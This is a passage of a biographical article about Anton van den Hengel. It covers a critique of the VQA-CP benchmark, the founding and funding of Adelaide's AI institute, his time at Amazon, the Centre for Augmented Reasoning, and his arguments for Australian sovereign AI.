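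To prove the point, Teney built a method that ignores the image and uses only enough of the question to determine its type. It counts how often each answer occurred in training, then picks an answer with probability inversely proportional to its count. If "yes" occurred 900 times and "no" 100 times, it answers "no" nine times out of ten.

This method scored 83.3 per cent on yes/no questions, compared with 72.8 for the best published method in the comparison. On questions whose answer is a number, it scored 49.3 per cent against 31.1. It got almost none of the remaining questions right, because they have too many possible answers for guessing to work. Another trick was to take an ordinary trained network and rule out its top-ranked answer, which raised its score on yes/no questions from 43 to 82 per cent.

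Researchers could exploit the inversion unintentionally. VQA-CP had no official validation set, the separate questions normally used to tune a method, so almost everyone tuned theirs on the test questions. This favoured any setting that happened to reverse the common answers.

The usual check that a method still worked on ordinary questions also failed. Researchers retrained the method on the original dataset, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common and there is little to invert. On that dataset, random guessing scored 65.6 per cent on yes/no questions and inverted guessing scored 64.1 per cent. On questions held back from the VQA-CP training set, random guessing scored 70.1 per cent and inverted guessing 55.4 per cent, so the damage was obvious. The paper therefore recommended testing the same trained model on both kinds of question, and concentrating on questions whose answer is neither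 yes, no nor a number.

The criticism also applied to the group's own method, by Teney, Ehsan Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, which did best on VQA-CP when it used the question types from which the benchmark had been built. According to the 2020 paper's statement of contributions, Teney started the project, designed the methods and ran the experiments, and van den Hengel edited the abstract and introduction.

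### A state-funded institute

On 9 December 2017, less than five months after the VQA win, the university announced that the ACVT would become the core of a new institute with van den Hengel as its director. South Australia would contribute A$7.1 million, including A$1.5 million prioritised for defence research, according to the University of Adelaide's *New research institute for machine learning* (2017). Interim vice-chancellor Mike Brooks, who had been writing papers with van den Hengel since 1995, spoke for the university. Brooks became provost and chaired AIML's advisory board.

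The state and the university agreed on four programs. By the end of 2018, AIML reported some progress on each:

| Program | First-year progress |
|---|---|
| Train people in AI | A new AI major in the university's bachelor's degrees |
| Work with the defence industry | A three-year agreement with Lockheed Martin |
| Make government more efficient | Work on a traffic management system, AddInsight |
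| Help small and medium-sized businesses, and attract research partners from abroad | Planning, after many local firms had proposed projects |

In return for its funding, the state received at least 18,000 hours of research on government projects over five years, according to iTnews' *Adelaide to open a machine learning institute*. That equals the work of about two full-time researchers, which left most of the institute's staff free for other work.

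Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, became AIML's first "foundation partner" and agreed to move a team from its Melbourne laboratory to Adelaide. AIML also won a share of two defence projects worth A$150,000 each, including one on AI for Australia's future submarines. It won further work on electronic warfare, the details of which are confidential. Its new civilian work included a guidance system for vineyards, which received a grant of A$134,000 from a state wine industry scheme.

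AIML reported over 100 researchers after its first year. That figure probably included research students, because its annual report lists just under 50 staff, including administrators. Six researchers led its main themes: Wu led visual question answering, Reid robotic vision, Shen machine learning theory, Tat-Jun Chin photogrammetry and 3D modelling, and Javen Shi the understanding of human behaviour. Shi also wrote papers with van den Hengel on systems that ask questions when they are uncertain. Van den Hengel led the theme on trusted autonomous systems, which are machines that work alongside people without constant control.

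The bacteria-screening machine that the ACVT had developed with LBT Innovations won the 2017 South Australian Science Excellence Award for research collaboration.

### "One of the top ten worldwide"

When he announced the institute, Brooks called the ACVT Australia's leading machine learning centre and one of the top ten in the world. He didn't give a measure, but a University of Adelaide brochure from about the same time, *Australian Institute for Machine Learning*, gives some idea of what the university had in mind. It claims first place on benchmarks for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and classifying overhead images. It also cites the VQA win, first place in 2017 on Cityscapes (a test of labelling street scenes), second place in a 2016 scene-labelling contest, and fourth place in the world for computer vision and pattern recognition papers in 2016.

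These are real achievements, but they don't show how whole institutions compare. A benchmark compares individual methods on one dataset, and the leader can change within months. The VQA win also depended on people from two other universities and Microsoft. The paper count comes closest to comparing research groups, but it covers one year and only part of machine learning.

After delays in preparing the building, AIML opened its permanent home on 17 February 2020 in a restored heritage building at Lot Fourteen, an innovation district on the site of the old Royal Adelaide Hospital. The state premier, Steven Marshall, attended the opening. According to Lot Fourteen (2020), the institute had created 60 local jobs and had 70 research students. In the University of Adelaide's *New home for world-leading innovation on Lot Fourteen*, van den Hengel, who would soon leave for Amazon, said that AIML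 had dealt with more than 100 organisations in two years and was developing products with ten small and medium-sized South Australian companies. The same announcement ranked AIML first in the world in "three key areas" of AI and machine learning, without naming the areas or the source of the ranking.

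## Amazon, the return to Adelaide and the case for Australian AI, 2020 to 2026

Van den Hengel joined Amazon as a director of applied science in April 2020, two months after the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) opened its building at Lot Fourteen. He stayed four years and formed the Australian arm of the company's International Machine Learning group, according to his University of Adelaide staff page. The job was in Adelaide, and he also ran a new federally funded research centre at AIML part-time.

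### Tomatoes and the catalogue

When Amazon Science profiled van den Hengel, he had about 25 staff with PhDs and 12 interns. AIML had 140 people when he left. He didn't remark on Amazon's faster pace, as academics who join the company usually do. At AIML he had been raising the money to pay everyone, delivering projects worth tens of millions of dollars and handling publicity, whereas Amazon gave him an engineering team and support systems.

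One of his group's projects used computer vision to inspect fresh produce, so that a customer who orders tomatoes gets good ones. Another dealt with Amazon's catalogue of hundreds of millions of items, each with a seller's description and pictures. The group wanted to combine the information in both, so that people could find a product even if they weren't sure how to describe it.

He had used Amazon's catalogue in his research before he joined the company. In *Image-Based Recommendations on Styles and Substitutes* (2015), Julian McAuley, Christopher Targett, Javen Shi and van den Hengel tried to predict from photographs which products go together. They used Amazon's lists of what else each product's buyers and viewers had bought or viewed, which gave them over 180 million links between almost 6 million products.

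A neural network first turned the photograph of each product i into a list of 4,096 numbers, xᵢ. Comparing these lists directly would only find products that look alike, and a shirt doesn't look like the trousers that go with it. So the group learned a table of numbers, Y, that converts each list into a much shorter one, and measured the distance between the short lists:

d(i, j) = ‖(xᵢ − xⱼ)Y‖²

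The estimated probability that two products are linked is then 1 / (1 + e^(d − c)), which is above one half when d is less than the threshold c. Training adjusts Y and c so that linked products are close together and unlinked ones far apart. The paper won a Test of Time Award in 2025 from the Association for Computing Machinery's information retrieval group, according to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *2023–2025 Research Outcomes and Impact*.

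Van den Hengel kept publishing with his Adelaide colleagues while he was at Amazon. A 2021 survey he wrote with Guansong Pang, Chunhua Shen and Longbing Cao covers deep learning for anomaly detection, the search for data that don't fit the usual pattern. It has 2,858 citations in Scopus, about six times as many as the group's paper on using looked-up facts to answer questions about images.

### Who ran AIML after him

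It is unclear exactly when van den Hengel stopped being AIML's director. Amazon Science wrote that he "departed" the university in April 2020, but his university page lists him, with no break, as a professor since 2009 and as AIML's Chief Scientist since 2019.

Simon Lucey, an Australian computer vision researcher from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, joined AIML in October 2020. He had also been principal scientist at Argo AI, a self-driving car company. *Prof Simon Lucey brings academic brilliance plus industry know-how* (Keenihan, 2020), an AIML article, introduced him as co-director alongside van den Hengel. Van den Hengel praised him as an example of a new model in which academics hold posts in industry and at a university at the same time, as van den Hengel was by then doing himself. Van den Hengel was still co-director when *AIML Co-Director Professor Anton van den Hengel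 awarded prestigious fellowship* (Keenihan) reported the fellowship he received that November.

So he seems to have continued to share the directorship formally for at least several months after joining Amazon, and Lucey later became sole director. The Chief Scientist date of 2019 may be a mistake, or van den Hengel may have held both titles for a while. It is also unclear who handled the institute's day-to-day management between April and October 2020. In December 2024, the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *AIML academics appointed Deputy Directors* (2024) listed Lucey as director and van den Hengel as founding director and Chief Scientist.

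In 2024, under Lucey, AIML attracted three large investments: A$12 million to help industry use AI, A$6 million from the Commonwealth Bank for basic research, and A$20 million for a responsible AI centre shared with CSIRO, the national science agency. Lucey stepped down in 2026 and moved into a new venture, according to Adelaide University's *AIML Director steps down, moves into new venture* (2026).

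Adelaide University opened in January 2026 after the University of Adelaide merged with the University of South Australia. Van den Hengel is a professor of machine learning there and directs the Centre for Augmented Reasoning, according to a University of Adelaide staff listing that he updated in February 2026. The Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *AIML members* page still lists him as Chief Scientist.

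### The Centre for Augmented Reasoning

The Centre for Augmented Reasoning (CAR) began with a four-year, A$20 million allocation in the federal budget of October 2020. Brookes reports in *University of Adelaide opens new AI centre* that Rex Patrick, an independent senator for South Australia, had lobbied for it. CAR hired its first program manager in August 2021 and launched that November with van den Hengel as director. Some accounts date the centre to 2020 and others to 2021 because the funding was announced a year before the launch.

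"Augmented reasoning" means combining machine learning's ability to find patterns with reasoning. Adelaide University's *Centre for Augmented Reasoning* gives visual question answering (VQA) and following directions through a building as examples, both of which van den Hengel's group was already working on. The group's 2016 fact-based VQA system illustrates the idea by pairing neural networks with databases of facts. The centre also hoped that people could tell computers what they wanted in ordinary conversation, without forms or programming.

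Van den Hengel said in 2025 that CAR's chosen question of how to combine recent progress in AI with "the things that we already know how to do" was still central to the field. He was right, but overseas companies developed many of the applications first. CAR's list of possible products includes websites that answer people's questions and machines that interview people instead of giving them forms. ChatGPT came out a year after CAR's launch, and commercial language models can now do both.

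CAR spent most of its money on people. Before the launch it was recruiting 15 researchers for 12 projects, and it planned nine PhD scholarships. It also had a A$3.5 million innovation fund, with a target of at least ten new commercial opportunities. The fund's later projects included a 13-week course for would-be founders, run with the investment firm Main Sequence Ventures. The course's first prize went to Sam Hodge, an AIML engineer whose company turns screenplays into rough videos with digital actors.

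By May 2025, CAR had supported 36 postdoctoral researchers and 12 PhD students, and its members had won 22 grants worth over A$35 million, according to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *CAR's legacy and continuing impact are lionised at celebration event* (2025). Van den Hengel thought CAR's greatest benefit was letting good researchers continue their research, because most other funding is for specific projects.

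According to the same article, CAR's members have contributed to over 2,000 publications. These can't all be the centre's own work, because the whole of AIML published 278 papers in 2023 and 302 in 2024, and at that rate would take almost seven years to publish 2,000. The total probably includes papers that CAR's members wrote elsewhere or before they joined.

It is less clear whether the government renewed the funding. AIML held a "legacy event" for CAR in May 2025, and its report for 2023 to 2025 says the centre "was" a four-year investment. But in early 2026 Adelaide University advertised a CAR-funded position, *Postdoctoral Researcher (Level B)*, lasting until December 2027. The advertisement mentions only the original A$20 million. The most likely explanation is that CAR is still spending its first grant, more slowly than planned, and has not received a second.

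### Recent research

In 2023 van den Hengel, Shi, Xinyu Li and Zhen Zhang won the Open Catalyst Challenge, a competition run by Meta's AI researchers. Entrants used machine learning to calculate how strongly a molecule sticks to the surface of a catalyst, which is slow to calculate from physics. The Adelaide entry succeeded in 46 per cent of cases. He is also a chief investigator at a national research centre on healthy housing, which uses machine learning to look for the best points to help people with their housing. He told Amazon Science that it is cheaper to house someone than to deal with the effects of homelessness.

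In more fundamental work, van den Hengel and his colleagues studied where a language model's ability to reason comes from. These models normally learn from enormous amounts of text, which teaches them facts and ways of processing information at the same time. Earlier studies had found that a model can also benefit from being trained first on procedural data, which are meaningless sequences generated by a simple program. Zachary Shinnick, Liangze Jiang, Hemanth Saratchandran, van den Hengel and Damien Teney investigated why in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025).

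Strings of balanced brackets, such as ( [ ] ), are one example of procedural data. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open, so a network that predicts the next symbol has to learn to look back to that bracket. This ability could be useful for other tasks too.

The group tested this in small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in a sequence, and other layers, called MLPs, which process each position separately. The experiments worked roughly as follows:

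1. Train a transformer on sequences generated by one rule.
2. Copy only some of its layers, for example the attention layers, into a new network, and set the rest to random values.
3. Train the new network on a different task, such as adding numbers, sorting them or finding an item in a long sequence.
4. Compare it with a network that started entirely from random values. If it does better, the copied layers must have held something useful.

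Training on different rules improved different skills. Most of the benefit usually came from the attention layers, but for some rules it came from the MLPs. The group also combined parts of models trained on different rules into a single network that gained more than one skill.

Shinnick and colleagues hope this will let models learn reasoning separately from knowledge, and so need less data. The idea resembles the old fact-based VQA system, which kept its facts in a database outside the network. But the experiments used small networks and artificial tasks, so they don't show that reasoning and knowledge can be separated in a large language model.

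Some of his projects are more playful. The American artist and musician Laurie Anderson worked with AIML on language models that imitate her writing and that of her late husband, Lou Reed, and the results appeared in an exhibition at the 2024 Adelaide Festival. Van den Hengel has also used machine learning to design a beer, after he and his colleagues drank and rated many others. He told Amazon Science that his favourite among his papers, and the least recognised, is about working out how to build a real Lego model of an object in a picture and whether the model will stand up.

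### Honours

The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE) elected him a fellow in November 2020. On its website, ATSE cites his research on images and his work in building AIML, and describes him as a powerful advocate for machine learning as a source of economic growth. He received the Australasian AI Outstanding Service Award in 2021. In 2025 he was elected to the CORE Academy, which recognises career-long contributions to computing in Australia and New Zealand.

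### From using AI to building it

Van den Hengel's public argument about AI has changed since 2020. At CAR's launch in 2021 he mostly talked about using it. He said that most of the jobs AI supports are in industries such as mining, farming and construction, and that Australian firms that were slow to adopt it would lose to foreign firms that weren't. By 2024 he was arguing that Australia had to build AI as well as use it.

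In 2022 the directors of CAR and AIML started the Kingston AI Group, made up of 14 professors from eight universities (16, according to a later account). Since at least May 2023 the group has asked the federal government for A$1 billion for AI research and development, about half for skills, including at universities and schools, and the rest for innovation. In April 2024 it published a report on AI and the economy, commissioned from the economist John Mangan. The group's members know the field well, but they work in universities that would probably receive some of the money.

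In a speech in Canberra in September 2024, van den Hengel said Australia was waiting for AI like a cargo cult (InnovationAus, *Lack of investment has created an ‘AI cargo cult’ in Australia*). Cargo cults are movements, originally in the Pacific islands, whose followers wait for goods to arrive from abroad. The government had just proposed mandatory guardrails for risky uses of AI, but that year's budget had no new money for AI research. He called the guardrails and "all of that fear" irrelevant, because AI "is not developed here".

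That goes too far. Australia no longer mass-produces cars, but it still sets safety rules for the cars sold there. A country can regulate an imported product as long as the seller cares enough about the market to comply. He made the point more carefully at the annual Julia Gillard Public Lecture in Adelaide on 23 October 2025, when he said that Australia can put up guardrails but is a very small market. This is a better argument, because a company could decide that complying with Australia's rules isn't worth the cost.

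At the same event he said, "We are many orders of magnitude short on our investment in sovereign AI." He defined sovereign AI as the AI capability that Australia needs to determine its own future. He can't have meant "many orders of magnitude" literally, since one order of magnitude is a factor of ten and even the A$1 billion that the Kingston group wanted was only 50 times CAR's budget. He also said that the countries Australia plays cricket against spend a lot more. "The only way that we gain control is to build our own AI", he said, according to the Australian Institute for Machine Learning's *We are many orders of magnitude short on our investment*.

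In an article for the investment newsletter Firstlinks, van den Hengel gave more practical reasons. He argued that Australians need to be able to use AI without sending their data to foreign companies or giving away their intellectual property, and that people who build AI in Australia gain the skills to start global businesses.

Ed Husic, the industry minister in 2024, replied to calls for more money by saying that the National Reconstruction Fund, a government investment fund, already had A$1 billion available for technologies of this kind. Van den Hengel wanted a different approach and admired Israel's, which backs first-time founders with odd ideas early so that private investors have something to invest in later.

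### Can Australia build its own?

The main objection is that Australia could not build AI good enough to replace what it imports. Hannah Merchant, a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made this argument in *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre. She argued that only the United States and China develop frontier AI, the most advanced systems, so Australia depends on the United States for it. An Australia with less sophisticated AI than its rivals, she wrote, would be less secure and could lose valuable industries. As her title suggests, she wanted Australia to manage its dependence.

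Van den Hengel had already answered part of this at the Gillard lecture, where he said, "We don't need to replicate the whole American system in Australia." He argued that the country only needs enough expertise to choose its own path. In 2024 he had called it ridiculous to ask whether Australia could outcompete Microsoft, and compared AI to electricity. Americans and Germans invented much of the electricity system, he argued, but Australia still built one.

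The comparison with electricity holds for some uses of AI but not others. Electricity generated in Adelaide is as good as electricity generated in California, so Australia lost nothing by building its own supply, but an Australian language model would probably be worse than the best American one. A weaker model may be good enough for a hospital that wants to summarise patients' notes without sending them overseas. The difference matters a lot in cyber defence, where the attacker may have the better model. The two positions are therefore partly compatible, since Australia could build models for sensitive everyday work and still need American ones for the hardest problems. But building its own AI would then give it only part of the control that van den Hengel wants.

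In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards and a new Office of AI to coordinate them. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *Five decisions that will define Australia’s AI future*, described this as a decisive shift from voluntary guidance to mandatory regulation. Van den Hengel thought regulation already got too much attention in AI policy. But the next month Charlton, an assistant minister, used van den Hengel's vocabulary when he argued in the *ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture* that Australia needs to turn its computing power into sovereign AI.

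In these speeches and articles, van den Hengel stresses the danger that Australia will depend on AI that other countries control. His remarks here don't address alignment, the separate problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He also seems relaxed about how ordinary people will cope with AI. At the Gillard lecture he recalled that in the early days of the internet, people thought everyone would need courses to use it. Children now use it better than he does, without any lessons, and he expects the same to happen with AI.
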